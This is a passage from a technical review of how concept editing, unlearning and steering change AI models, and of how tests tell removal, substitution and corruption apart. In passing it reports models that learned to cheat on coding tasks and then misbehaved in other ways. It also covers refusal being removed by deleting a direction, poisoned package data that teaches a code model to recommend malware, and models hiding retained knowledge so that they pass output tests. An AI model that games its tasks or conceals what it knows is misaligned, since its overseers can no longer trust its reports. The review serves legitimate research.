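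*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) shows most clearly that a wanted trait can appear without an unwanted one. It trained a model on all-capitals Spanish answers, with an added instruction that the model always speaks Spanish. When the instruction was removed after training, the model answered in English, still in capitals. Training made only the capitals a general habit, because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish.

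Later in 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied the same idea to models that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved in other ways. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced the other misbehaviour, but they continued to cheat.

### When suppression is enough

A safety edit doesn't always need to install a replacement behaviour. If a model must not explain how to make a biological weapon, a refusal, a vague reply and gibberish all keep the instructions from the user. Requiring one particular response would make the edit harder to build and could lead a developer to reject one that works. With suppression, the developer also doesn't have to decide what the right behaviour is, and so can't install a wrong one. For example, adding the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, and a code model taught from a poisoned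 package index would learn to recommend malware.

The argument holds only if every likely failure is acceptable. A confident but wrong description of a medicine may hurt someone who trusts it, even though a wrong description of a weapon may be harmless because the weapon wouldn't work. The RMU model that produced a made-up description of Vioxx had lost much of its hazardous knowledge, but its output contained no warning that the description was made up. Even incoherent output from an autonomous agent can do damage if a program executes it as a command.

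Suppression also has to last. If a developer releases a model's weights, someone else may be able to bring the bad behaviour back with a mask, a tuned input or further training. Installing a good behaviour doesn't solve this problem, since deleting a set of directions undid most of the honesty that reflection training had added to the fabrication reports.

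## What the cases share and where they differ

None of the studies demonstrated an edit that reliably replaced an old concept with a chosen one and also made the old one unrecoverable. The table shows how each of the eight cases fell short.

| Case | Operation | Removed | Installed | Default | Source recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden fact in a language model | Turn the source down and the target up | The old answer, in most trials | The intended answer, in 31% of state swaps | A related wrong answer or broken text | Unknown while the edit is running |
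| Object in a photograph | Delete a direction from the visual tokens, or overwrite them | The object, from 39% of captions with its own direction | The new object, in 59% of captions, but only with varied tokens | The rest of the scene | Often: the model still affirmed the object in half of the photographs |
| Property in a representation | Equalise the class means | What a linear classifier can read | Nothing, unless the editor specifies a class | A value between the classes | Often, with a nonlinear classifier |
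| Fact in the weights | Change what a layer returns for a subject | The old answer to the edited prompt | The new answer to that prompt, but often not its consequences | The old fact, on questions that reach it another way | Yes, for most facts |
| Knowledge, by unlearning | Train against the forget set | Most of the forgotten answers | Nothing, or a refusal | Repetition, paraphrase or invention | Partly, for example with multiple-choice questions |
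| Concept in an image generator | Reverse the prompt's influence or redirect it | The object, on direct prompts | The anchor, if the editor chose one | A related object or a generic picture | Usually, except after the most destructive edits |
| Refusal | Delete one direction | Most refusals | Nothing | An answer to the request | Largely: the model could still recognise harm |
| Safety training | Reroute, unlearn or train on reflections | Harmful, invented or dishonest output | Real package names or honest reports, where training specified them | Broken text after rerouting | Partly, in the test with fabricated bugs |

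### Breaking one part, supplying all of them

An editor can remove a concept by breaking any one part that the model needs for it, but must supply all the parts together to install one. This explanation covers much of the table, and Birardi and Paulo's contrast between coverage and specificity is a version of the same idea.

Suppose an output depends on three parts, each of which is on or off. If AND joins them, every part is necessary for the output. Switching off any one removes the output, but an editor who starts with all three off must switch them all on to produce it. If OR joins them, any one part is sufficient. The editor can then produce the output by switching on a single part, but must switch off all three to remove it.

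Removal and installation can therefore succeed at different rates even when an edit is equally good at breaking old parts and setting new ones. If an edit changes each of three parts correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others, it breaks at least one old part in 1 − 0.3³ = 97% of trials and sets all three new parts in 0.7³ = 34%. These are the removal and installation rates when the concept needs all three parts (AND). The state swaps came close, with 92.8% and 31.4%, although a made-up model with one adjustable number can match two rates by chance. When any one part is enough (OR), the two percentages are reversed. With only one part, they are equal, which may be why deleting a single direction stopped most refusals and adding it caused them.

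Some experiments suggest that installation needs several parts together. Birardi and Paulo tried to make Gemma name Facebook's founder by amplifying only the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential of 67 Facebook features. The full set produced Mark Zuckerberg, but none of the smaller sets did at any strength. It may not take all 67, though. About four hand-picked features were enough to install Austin, so the smaller Facebook sets may have failed because the most influential features were the wrong ones.

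Bhattacharjee found a clearer interaction in LLaVA, where the edit needed both coverage and variety. Making the new tokens more varied raised the rate at which the model named the target by 7 percentage points when the tokens filled a quarter of an object's area, and by 37 points when they filled the whole area.

The gap isn't universal, though. In the Concept Lens results of Gong and colleagues, deleting the source removed its answer more often than adding the partner installed the partner's answer, by 27 to 37 percentage points on four of the five models. On Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, the two rates were almost equal, at 58.3% and 58.0%. The top-ten scoring somewhat favors installation over removal, because an old answer that falls from first place to ninth still counts as present, while a new one that rises to ninth counts as installed. Even so, the Llama result is hard to reconcile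 with a general rule that removal is easier.

### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

Researchers can test for necessity and sufficiency with activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Copying Louvre activations into the Colosseum run, called noising, shows which parts the model needs in order to answer "Rome". Copying Colosseum activations into the Louvre run, called denoising, shows which parts are enough to restore that answer.

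Noising and denoising can identify different parts of a model as important. If two parts feed a third through an AND, noising any of the three destroys the answer, but denoising only one of the first two doesn't restore it, because the other is still wrong. If they feed it through an OR, noising only one of the first two does nothing, because the other still works, while denoising either one restores the answer. A researcher who uses only one test can therefore miss parts that matter.

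Heimersheim and Nanda's invented circuit for "Nobel Peace Prize" shows why it also matters where an edit is made. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two to produce "Prize". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both input words are necessary. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", because the value copied into it was computed from the correct versions of everything before it.

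An editor who makes a change late in the model therefore has fewer parts to supply, but the change is closer to inserting a finished answer than a concept. Replacing "Austin" with "Sacramento" just before the output would change the answer to the question about the capital without making the model treat the state as California.

Ablation resembles noising, so a high removal rate is evidence that the edit disrupted something necessary for producing the concept, but not that the same features would be enough to produce it elsewhere.

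### Self-repair

Some backups become important only after an edit. In self-repair, later components tend to make up for one that a researcher has ablated. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual sentences. It measured how much each layer's output directly raised the score of the model's top answer, then replaced that output with the layer's output on other prompts and measured how far the score fell.

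Ablating a layer should lower the top answer's score by at least the layer's direct contribution, since ablation also deprives later layers of input. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less. In the examples shown, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation, and MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. The model was trained without randomly switching parts off, so this self-repair doesn't depend on that kind of training.

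According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the compensation in that study was about 70%. At that rate, ablating a component that adds 1 to an answer's score lowers the score by only 0.3. The model may still give the same answer, so an editor may wrongly conclude that the component hardly mattered.

Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), found that the repair is imperfect and noisy, and sometimes overshoots. Part of it comes from rescaling, because models divide the residual stream by a measure of its size before using it. If two perpendicular contributions are 3 and 4 units long, their sum is 5 units long, and the second counts for 4/5 = 0.8 after the division. Removing the first raises this to 4/4 = 1, even though no other component has changed its output in response.

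*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of repair that goes beyond rescaling. (This is a different Gong from the one behind Concept Lens.) GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", using three attention heads that write the right name. Ablating all three lowers Mary's lead over John only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly triple their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of ablating each alone. With the normalisation held fixed, the backup heads still kept about 80% of the growth in their importance.

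An editor can't find a fully dormant backup by ablating heads one at a time, because the backup looks just like an irrelevant head while the main heads work. Gong, Lu and colleagues therefore ablate each head with and without the main heads present, and rank heads by how much the effect grows when the main heads are absent. A backup outranked another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.

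Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no backup switches on. In their account, some components always oppose a signal in proportion to its strength, and ablation releases that opposition. They write a component's contribution to the answer as

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is gone, and −1 when the signal has the value it would have for the opposite answer. The slope γ is negative for a component that opposes the signal. If, for illustration, own = 0.1 and γ = −0.5, the contribution rises by 0.5, from −0.4 normally to 0.1 once the signal is gone, even though the component follows the same rule in both cases.

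They tested this on four models that judged statements true or false. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between. The evidence comes mainly from this one task, but the backup heads in GPT-2 fit the account fairly well. They already contributed before the ablation, and their contribution grew gradually as the researchers removed more of the main heads.

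The formula also shows that an ablation can reverse and strengthen a signal instead of removing it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 for a true statement and 2 for its false counterpart. The neutral value is 3, so λ, the activation minus 3, is 1 for the true statement and −1 for the false one. Setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −3, which is three times as far towards "false" as the false statement's value.

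Self-correction may also make it harder to install a concept. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), Patrawala, Feng and colleagues found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes wrote in the direction of the missing contribution. Along some directions, a layer's response to a change was about −1 times that change, so hardly any of the change remained one layer later.

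A concept added along such a direction would quickly disappear. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this is why steering often needs extreme amplification, but they didn't steer a model to test this. GPT-2 lacks the correction but has some of the best-documented backup heads, so the correction can't be the only cause of self-repair.

### Why random edits disagree

If breaking any necessary part is enough, random damage should often remove a concept. The controls disagree about whether it does:

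| Study | Random edit | Source gone after random edit | Source gone after concept edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birardi and Paulo | Many features turned down or amplified by 20 | 74–88% | 38–93% |
| Gong and colleagues (Concept Lens) | One direction added | 3–10% | 51–92% |
| Bhattacharjee | One direction deleted | 0.7% | 39.3% |

The ranges cover different kinds of question in Birardi and Paulo's study and different models in Gong and colleagues'. For Concept Lens, the last column covers adding the partner's direction without deleting the source. Besides being scored differently, the edits differ greatly in size. Ten state swaps that Birardi and Paulo list each involved 130 to 282 features, 69 to 93 of them amplified, and the random sets were just as large. Changing that many features will probably disturb something the answer needs, whereas changing a single direction probably won't.

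Much of the damage may come from turning down the source features rather than from amplification. For each of the same ten swaps, Birardi and Paulo fitted a line to the change in the model's predictions at amplification factors from 5 to 20. In eight of the ten, extending the line to a factor of zero still gives more than half of the change at factor 20. But these were labelled features, not random ones, and the change may rise steeply between 0 and 5, where there were no measurements.

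Birardi and Paulo also searched for better amplification factors for the random sets, which still removed the source in 69–86% of pairs. The search favoured runs that brought the target closest to the top, and it could keep the original factor of 20, so this result doesn't show that gentle random edits are destructive.

Bhattacharjee's control may be too weak. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically only about 1/32 of the activation's length. If the control matched the length of the direction and not the size of the resulting change, deleting the random direction would barely alter the activation. Concept Lens provides the stronger test because its random directions were as large as the concept's.

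A concept is easy to remove with an edit large enough to disrupt almost anything, but such an edit may also damage the rest of the output, as it did when Bhattacharjee deleted LLaVA's average activation. Removing one concept while keeping the rest is harder, especially when the model has backups or second routes to the answer.

### Three patterns

The most common result of the state swaps was that the old answer was removed but the new one was not installed. Gradient ascent and linear erasure should also remove a concept without installing another, since neither specifies a target. When a swap fails this way, the edit has broken something the old answer depended on but hasn't supplied enough of what the new answer requires.

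**Installation without removal** occurs when a new signal outweighs an old one that remains. An edited model answers "krypton" while its weights still hold "radium", and LLaVA can affirm both the truck and the giraffe. The new concept may work well, but the old one can return when something weakens the new signal, as the masks and tuned inputs did for edited facts.

Removing a concept looks like redirection only when the model has a suitable default to fall back on. Chat models answered requests after losing their refusal direction, true birthplaces returned after NPO, and FLUX produced a white stop sign. In each case, the edit removed an obstacle to an output the model could already produce.

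An editor can mistake this third pattern for control over the result. The mistake becomes clear when the editor wants something other than the default. FLUX, for example, produced a blue apple only when the researchers amplified blue as well as suppressing red.

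## Tests that tell removal, substitution and corruption apart

To evaluate a concept edit, the editor should write down beforehand what the edited model ought to do. An editor who chooses the goal after seeing the results can call almost anything a success. For example, if the edited model answers "Oklahoma City", the edit has failed if it was meant to replace Texas with California, but succeeded if it was only meant to stop the model from saying "Austin".

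### What the edit is for

The goal also determines what counts as evidence. *Position* argues that researchers use the word "unlearning" for several goals that need different measures. Only one of them, deleting the influence of a dataset, has a fixed standard:

Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

Θ′ is the unlearned model, and Θ_R is a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Training involves chance, so L denotes the probability distribution over the models a procedure can produce. The two distributions should differ by at most a tolerance τ under a stated distance measure.

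The other goals depend on a policy choice that retraining can't settle. For example, if a model is supposed to forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone has to decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital.

| Goal | What success looks like | What to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | The information stays out of the output under stated conditions | Requests that users or attackers might make |
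| Refusal | The model declines the right requests and answers the rest | A test set with both kinds of request |
| Editing | The model gives the new answer and draws its consequences | The answer the editor chose |
| Data deletion | The model behaves as if it had never seen the data | A retrained model |

A measure that suits one goal can be misleading for another. *Position* describes a hypothetical company that trained a model on another developer's mathematical solutions without permission and now has to delete the solutions' influence. If the model refused to reproduce them, it would pass an output test, but it might keep the general mathematical skill it gained from them. That would be acceptable if the goal were suppression, but it would fail as deletion unless a model retrained without the solutions had the same skill.

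*Position* argues that a claim of deletion means the same thing even if nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model for every request. A developer can use a substitute for the retrained model, such as the last checkpoint from before the data entered training, and say what it leaves out. Ren and colleagues use "unlearning" more loosely, for both removal and suppression, but they also want the measure to fit the intention.

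### One hundred invented prompts

Suppose an editor tests a swap from Texas to California on 100 prompts (the numbers are invented). Before the edit, the model gives the Texas answer to every prompt and answers the matching California prompts correctly, so missing knowledge can't explain a failure. After the edit, the Texas answer is gone from 90 outputs and the California answer appears in 30.

These two counts don't determine the number of clean swaps. It can't exceed 30, because only 30 outputs contain the target. It can't be below 20 either, because only 10 outputs still contain the source, and even if all 10 also contain the target, another 20 contain the target alone. With N prompts, R removals and T appearances of the target, the number of clean swaps C satisfies

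max(0, R + T − N) ≤ C ≤ min(R, T)

To find the actual number, the tester has to score both concepts on the same outputs. Suppose this gives 24 clean swaps:

| | Target present | Target absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source gone | 24 | 66 | 90 |
| Source present | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The next step is to read the 66 outputs that contain neither answer. Suppose 20 name another state's capital, 10 are vague phrases and 36 are broken text. The wrong capitals are substitutions, and the broken texts are signs of corruption. The 24 clean swaps need reading too, because an incoherent output such as "Sacramento Sacramento Sacramento" also contains the target and not the source. If six of them look like this, 18 coherent clean swaps remain.

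The tester should still divide 18 by 100. If the 10 outputs that kept the source are all coherent, there are 58 coherent outputs, and dividing by 58 instead would give a success rate of 31%. An edit could raise that rate just by garbling the model's outputs on difficult prompts.

Even a coherent clean swap may have changed only one word. If in 11 of the 18 cases the model also answers "the Pacific" when asked which ocean the state borders, only those 11 are good evidence that the edit installed a new concept.

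Now the tester runs a control, a random edit that changes the activations by the same amount:

| Outputs out of 100 | Concept edit | Control edit |
|---|---|---|
| Source gone | 90 | 80 |
| Source gone and text coherent | 48 | 10 |
| Clean swap | 24 | 1 |
| Clean swap and text coherent | 18 | 0 |

The edit removes Texas in particular on a good share of the 100 prompts, but it installs California on only 18 and breaks the text on 42. The total removal counts, 90 for the edit and 80 for the control, make it look as if the edit mostly just disrupted the model. But the control removed Texas mainly by breaking the text. Among coherent outputs, the edit removed Texas 48 times and the control 10. With only 100 prompts, the 18% rate for California could be off by about eight percentage points in either direction.

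None of these prompts measures damage to unrelated abilities. Bhattacharjee's retention score partly measures this for captions, but testing a language model requires separate questions, including some close to the edited concept. Ren and colleagues describe a useful variation that puts a question about forgotten material next to one about retained material. Unlearned models then tend to fail on both, which a tester would miss by asking the two kinds of question separately.

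### Controls fitted to the wrong labels

A random edit can be too weak a control. Researchers usually find a concept's direction by fitting it to data, and fitting alone may produce a direction that affects the output, even if that direction is unrelated to the concept.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, ran such a test in an experiment on how models explain their answers. Each multiple-choice question included a false hint that a domain expert had concluded the answer was a particular option, such as (B). In three models, the hint raised the rate of choosing that wrong option by 64–68 percentage points, but the models' later explanations rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the models still used the hint internally when they wrote those explanations.

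To find a direction for the hint, Eftekharizadeh ran each question i with different hinted options c and modelled the activation as

h_ic = α_i + β_c + ε_ic

α_i is the part due to the question, β_c is the part due to the hinted option, and ε_ic is the remainder. The direction from option X to option X′ is β_X′ − β_X, scaled to length 1. Eftekharizadeh ablated this direction at the point where the model gives its answer, then measured how far the first word of the explanation shifted towards what it would have been with the other hint. A score of 1 means the shift was as large as the one caused by changing the hint.

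The direction seemed to work in Llama 3.2 3B. It predicted the difference between two hints very well (R² of about 0.95). Ablating it gave a score of 0.0028, a tiny effect but reliably larger than that of random directions drawn to match the spread of the model's activations.

Eftekharizadeh then repeated the fitting with the option labels scrambled separately for every question. The resulting direction carried no consistent information about which option the hint had named, yet ablating it reproduced 61–76% of the effect. Under the rules fixed in advance, this share had to be clearly below 50%. The result therefore failed this test, although it had passed the comparison with random directions.

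The scrambled direction is a harder test than a random one because the fitting still builds it from real differences between activations for two hints. It keeps much of what changes when the hint changes, while a random direction matches only the overall spread. Scrambling is still an imperfect control because it also changes which options the fitting compares. Failing this test doesn't prove that the model ignores the hint, and Eftekharizadeh concludes only that this experiment did not establish that the model uses the hint.

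Edits that copy activations from another run need a similar control. In the same study, copying activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage moved the output by 0.194, while copying them from a run with a different hint moved it by 0.189. Almost all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from elsewhere, regardless of the hint used in that run.

A tester also has to set the rules before looking at the final results. Eftekharizadeh used one set of questions to choose the settings and another for the final test. In Llama 3.2 1B, ablating the hint direction had a small, statistically significant effect of 0.0018 on the first set, but the estimate on the second was −0.0006, which was indistinguishable from zero.

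### Measuring the size of the edit

Two directions of equal length can produce edits of very different sizes. For ablation, the size is |h·v|. Take an activation h = (3, 4) and three directions of length 1:

| Direction v | Size of the edit, \|h·v\| |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 5 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

If the second direction is the concept and the third is the control, the concept edit will almost certainly have a larger effect than the control, because the control changes nothing.

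After the experiments, Eftekharizadeh measured how much each edit changed the activation. In the 3B model, ablating the scrambled direction changed it about as much as ablating the real one (0.83–1.04 times as much), so a larger control edit doesn't explain why the real one failed. Ablating the random direction changed the activation about 1.9 times as much as ablating the real one.

The sizes of the edits mattered most for the only result that passed every rule. In the 1B model, Eftekharizadeh replaced the activation's component along the hint direction with its value under the other hint. The effect was small but clearly larger than that of either control. However, the edit was roughly three times as large as the scrambled control and twelve times as large as the random one, so its size may explain the difference.

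### Trying to bring the source back

An edit that has passed all these checks may still have only suppressed the source. Recovery tests check for this, and a simple one is to train the edited model a little more. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on a model edited with RMU to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. Training on just five examples from the retain set raised the model's accuracy on questions about that knowledge from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%.

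Another method leaves the model alone and asks the same question many times. Most evaluations record only the most probable answer, but deployed models usually pick among probable tokens at random, and a forgotten answer may appear on the fiftieth attempt. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure this with

leak@k = E[max(S_1, …, S_k)]

where S_j scores how much of the forgotten answer the j-th sample reveals. If each sample either leaks or doesn't, and c out of n samples leak, the estimate is

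1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n, so the formula gives the share of possible batches of k that contain at least one leak. If 4 of 200 samples leak, the result is 2% for k = 1 and 98% for k = 128.

The measured rates also rose steeply on TOFU. RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples the model's answers during unlearning and adds the leaks to the forget set.

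| Model | leak@1 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the data | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| Gradient ascent with retain data | 0.261 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods fail to make models forget. But a retrained model that never saw the answers still has a leakage score of 0.622 at 128 samples, so most of the 0.745 score for NPO, an unlearning method, could come from lucky guesses. In another test, a model retrained without the relevant article was asked which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel in Poland, and it found the answer, 669, within 64 attempts.

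RULE is worse than NPO when judged as data deletion, because it is further from the retrained model, but far better as suppression. On the hazardous biology questions, NPO leaked nothing only because its output was gibberish.

A third kind of test works inside the model. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, took image classifiers that had unlearned one class, such as birds, and tried to restore it by steering. They identified features specific to the class and changed each one at a middle layer according to

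ĥ_j = h_unl,j + α(h_orig,j − h_unl,j)

h_orig,j is the feature's value when the original model sees the same picture, and h_unl,j is its value in the unlearned model. With α = 1, this copies the original value. Jang and colleagues used α = 10, so a feature at 1 in the unlearned model and 3 in the original goes to 21.

Steering reversed most of the 12 unlearning methods tested. A model trained on random labels to forget birds recognised 0% of them, but steering raised this to 100%. In a second dataset, where the forgotten class was gas pumps, steering raised recognition from 0% to 99.8%. Steering was less effective against a few methods. Recognition stayed at 0% with EU-K, which resets some layers, and never exceeded 7.4% with Bad-T. With CF-K, it stayed below 1% for gas pumps but reached 27.2% for birds.

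But steering also raised bird recognition from 0% to 99.6% in a model retrained without birds. Jang and colleagues explain that this model started from a checkpoint pretrained on a huge image collection and kept its general features for birds. Those features can't fully explain the result, because the retrained model had no pictures labelled "bird" to teach it which output means "bird", so good bird features alone shouldn't produce that label. The tenfold amplification may have pushed the activations so far from normal that an output the model had never learned to use scored highest. Copying features of another class at the same strength would test this.

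### When the test supplies the answer

Recovery tests can add information to a model that then looks like recovered knowledge. Feng and colleagues showed this with Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed. They trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictional authors and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the unseen authors improved considerably, although it had no forgotten knowledge to recover. The questions apparently share patterns that help a model guess. If an unlearned model improves after the same training, it hasn't necessarily recovered what it had forgotten.

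The effect of tuned prompts is harder to judge. Łucki and colleagues used fewer than ten questions to tune a prefix of 100 tokens, which raised an unlearned model's accuracy on about 1,300 questions to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues compare how much information the prefix can hold with how much the answers require:

- **Prefix:** 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits
- **Answers:** 1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

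The prefix could therefore hold all the answers in principle, but this is weak evidence that it did, because fewer than ten questions can't supply 1,300 answers. In a more direct test, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then tuned a prefix on that model with seven questions. The same prefix raised the ordinary version's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that a prefix can carry knowledge about the forget set, but the prefix might just make the model better at multiple-choice questions, much as Baser and colleagues' tuned vectors improved unedited models.

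A model's score also depends on how the tester reads its answer. With a tuned prefix, one unlearned model scored 53.9% when the tester compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but 26.3% when the model wrote the answer itself. Feng and colleagues recommend testing several formats and limiting how much information a recovery test may add. Ren and colleagues cite the extreme case, in which freely tuned input vectors made models produce facts they had never been trained on.

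Two precautions make recovery tests more reliable. One is to test on facts not used in the tuning, as Baser and colleagues did. The other, which *Position* recommends, is to run the same test on a retrained model. If that model improves just as much, the improvement is not specific to the unlearned model.

A failed attempt to recover the source shows only that the method used did not work. The source might still return with more training, a different question format or a better prefix. EU-K's 0% is also ambiguous, because its reset layers may have lost the class or may no longer read features in the form that the original model uses.

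### Comparing with a model that never saw the data

For data deletion, the most direct test compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. A fixed list of correct answers is a poor basis for the comparison. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to remove 1% of TOFU from Llama 3.1 8B. TOFU's standard forgetting score, for which 0 is ideal, improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but in the paper's examples the model still recited the answers it was meant to forget word for word. The score uses paraphrased answers. With the original wording instead, it fell to −31.05.

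Their own measure, FADE, has each model judge the other's answers:

FADE = E_(x∼p_r)[log(p_r(x)/p_u(x))] + E_(x∼p_u)[log(p_u(x)/p_r(x))]

p_r(x) and p_u(x) are the probabilities that the retrained and the unlearned model give to an answer x. The first average covers answers sampled from the retrained model and the second covers answers sampled from the unlearned one. Cho and colleagues sample 100 answers per question.

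Suppose the only possible answers are "a dermatologist" and a refusal. The retrained model guesses "a dermatologist" 99% of the time and refuses 1% of the time, while the unlearned model does the opposite. Each half of the formula is then 0.99 × log 99 − 0.01 × log 99 = 4.5, so FADE is 9.0. Two identical models would score 0. A test that checked only for the forgotten answer would not distinguish the retrained model from the unlearned one, since neither gives that answer.

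Retraining the same model twice doesn't give identical results, so Cho and colleagues also computed FADE between models retrained with different random seeds. None of five unlearning methods came close to that baseline on TOFU. One question was about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father. The retrained models gave plausible guesses, such as a dermatologist in Taipei or a videographer. After gradient ascent, the model repeated the word "narratives", and a model trained with a preference method sometimes answered that the subject was beyond its understanding.

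With image generators, every unlearning method raised FADE above its starting value. Before unlearning, a model that could paint like Van Gogh was 108.2 from its retrained counterpart. After ESD, a classifier detected the style in none of the model's pictures, but the distance had risen to 209.4. Two retrained models were only 1.92 apart. These distances are approximate, because the image version of FADE is an approximation. When asked for Van Gogh, the retrained models drew in a consistent but wrong style, whereas ESD's pictures had no particular style.

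Reciting the old answer, refusing and writing gibberish all increase a model's distance from the retrained model, so a high FADE score doesn't mean that the model remembers a lot. Gibberish can increase the distance most, because the retrained model assigns it such a low probability. The tester still has to read the outputs to tell which of these happened.

### When no such model exists

Often there is no retrained model to use. Nobody can easily train a large language model without any text that mentions Texas. For a swap, the tester can instead compare the edited model with an ordinary run on a prompt about the target. For unlearning, Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, propose a comparison with facts the model never learned:

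Δ = loss of the unlearned model − loss of the base model

The base model is the version from before training on the facts. The tester computes Δ for reworded versions of the forgotten facts and for similar facts that neither model has seen. If Δ is clearly lower for the forgotten facts, the unlearned model still predicts them better than it should.

With too few facts, the test cannot fail any model. Eight results, from four forgotten and four unseen facts, can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. If 20 unlearned models are compared at the usual 5% level, the strictest threshold is 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which is below that minimum. With four forgotten and 16 unseen facts, the smallest possible p-value falls to about 0.0002.

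Yang and Yeung also checked the test on models for which they knew the correct result. They taught nine small models nonsense facts in five training runs each, for 45 cases in all, and produced a retrained counterpart for each case. The test rejected the model that knew the facts in all 45 cases and accepted the retrained one in 44. With an earlier set of fixed pass marks, the retrained model had met all of them in only one case. Any evaluation should include this kind of check, since a pass mark that the ideal model can't meet gives no information about other models.

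The comparison fails when facts are guessable, because the test can't distinguish an answer that a model remembers from one that it can infer. On TOFU, even the retrained model predicts the forgotten answers fairly well, with a loss of about 0.5–2, compared with about 8 for new questions, so the test rejected every unlearned model.

Deliberately suppressing answers can also let a model pass output tests while it still knows the facts. Yang and Yeung took models that knew the facts and subtracted 10 from the scores of the tokens in the answers they were supposed to forget. In 12 of 45 cases, the altered model passed every test based on outputs alone, including a comparison with the retrained model. They point out that such a model relearns the facts immediately, so further training would reveal the suppression.

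The table sets out what each test can separate.

| Test | Can separate | Cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Source score | Removal from no effect | Substitution, refusal and corruption from one another |
| Target score | Outputs with the target from those without it | A clean swap from an output with both concepts |
| Clean swaps on the same trials | Replacement from removal without installation | A changed word from an installed concept |
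| Follow-up questions | Installation from a changed word | Erasure of the source from suppression |
| Reading the outputs | Substitution, refusal and broken text | Lost knowledge from hidden knowledge |
| Unrelated questions | A narrow edit from general corruption | Erasure from suppression |
| Random edit of equal size | An effect of the chosen direction from general disturbance | An effect of the concept from an effect of the fitting |
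| Scrambled labels, with edit sizes checked | An effect of the concept from an effect of the fitting | No use of the concept from use by an untested route |
| Recovery, also run on a model that never had the source | Suppression from erasure, if only the edited model recovers | Erasure from suppression that this method can't undo |
| FADE | A match with the retrained model from any departure | Retained knowledge, refusal and corruption from one another |
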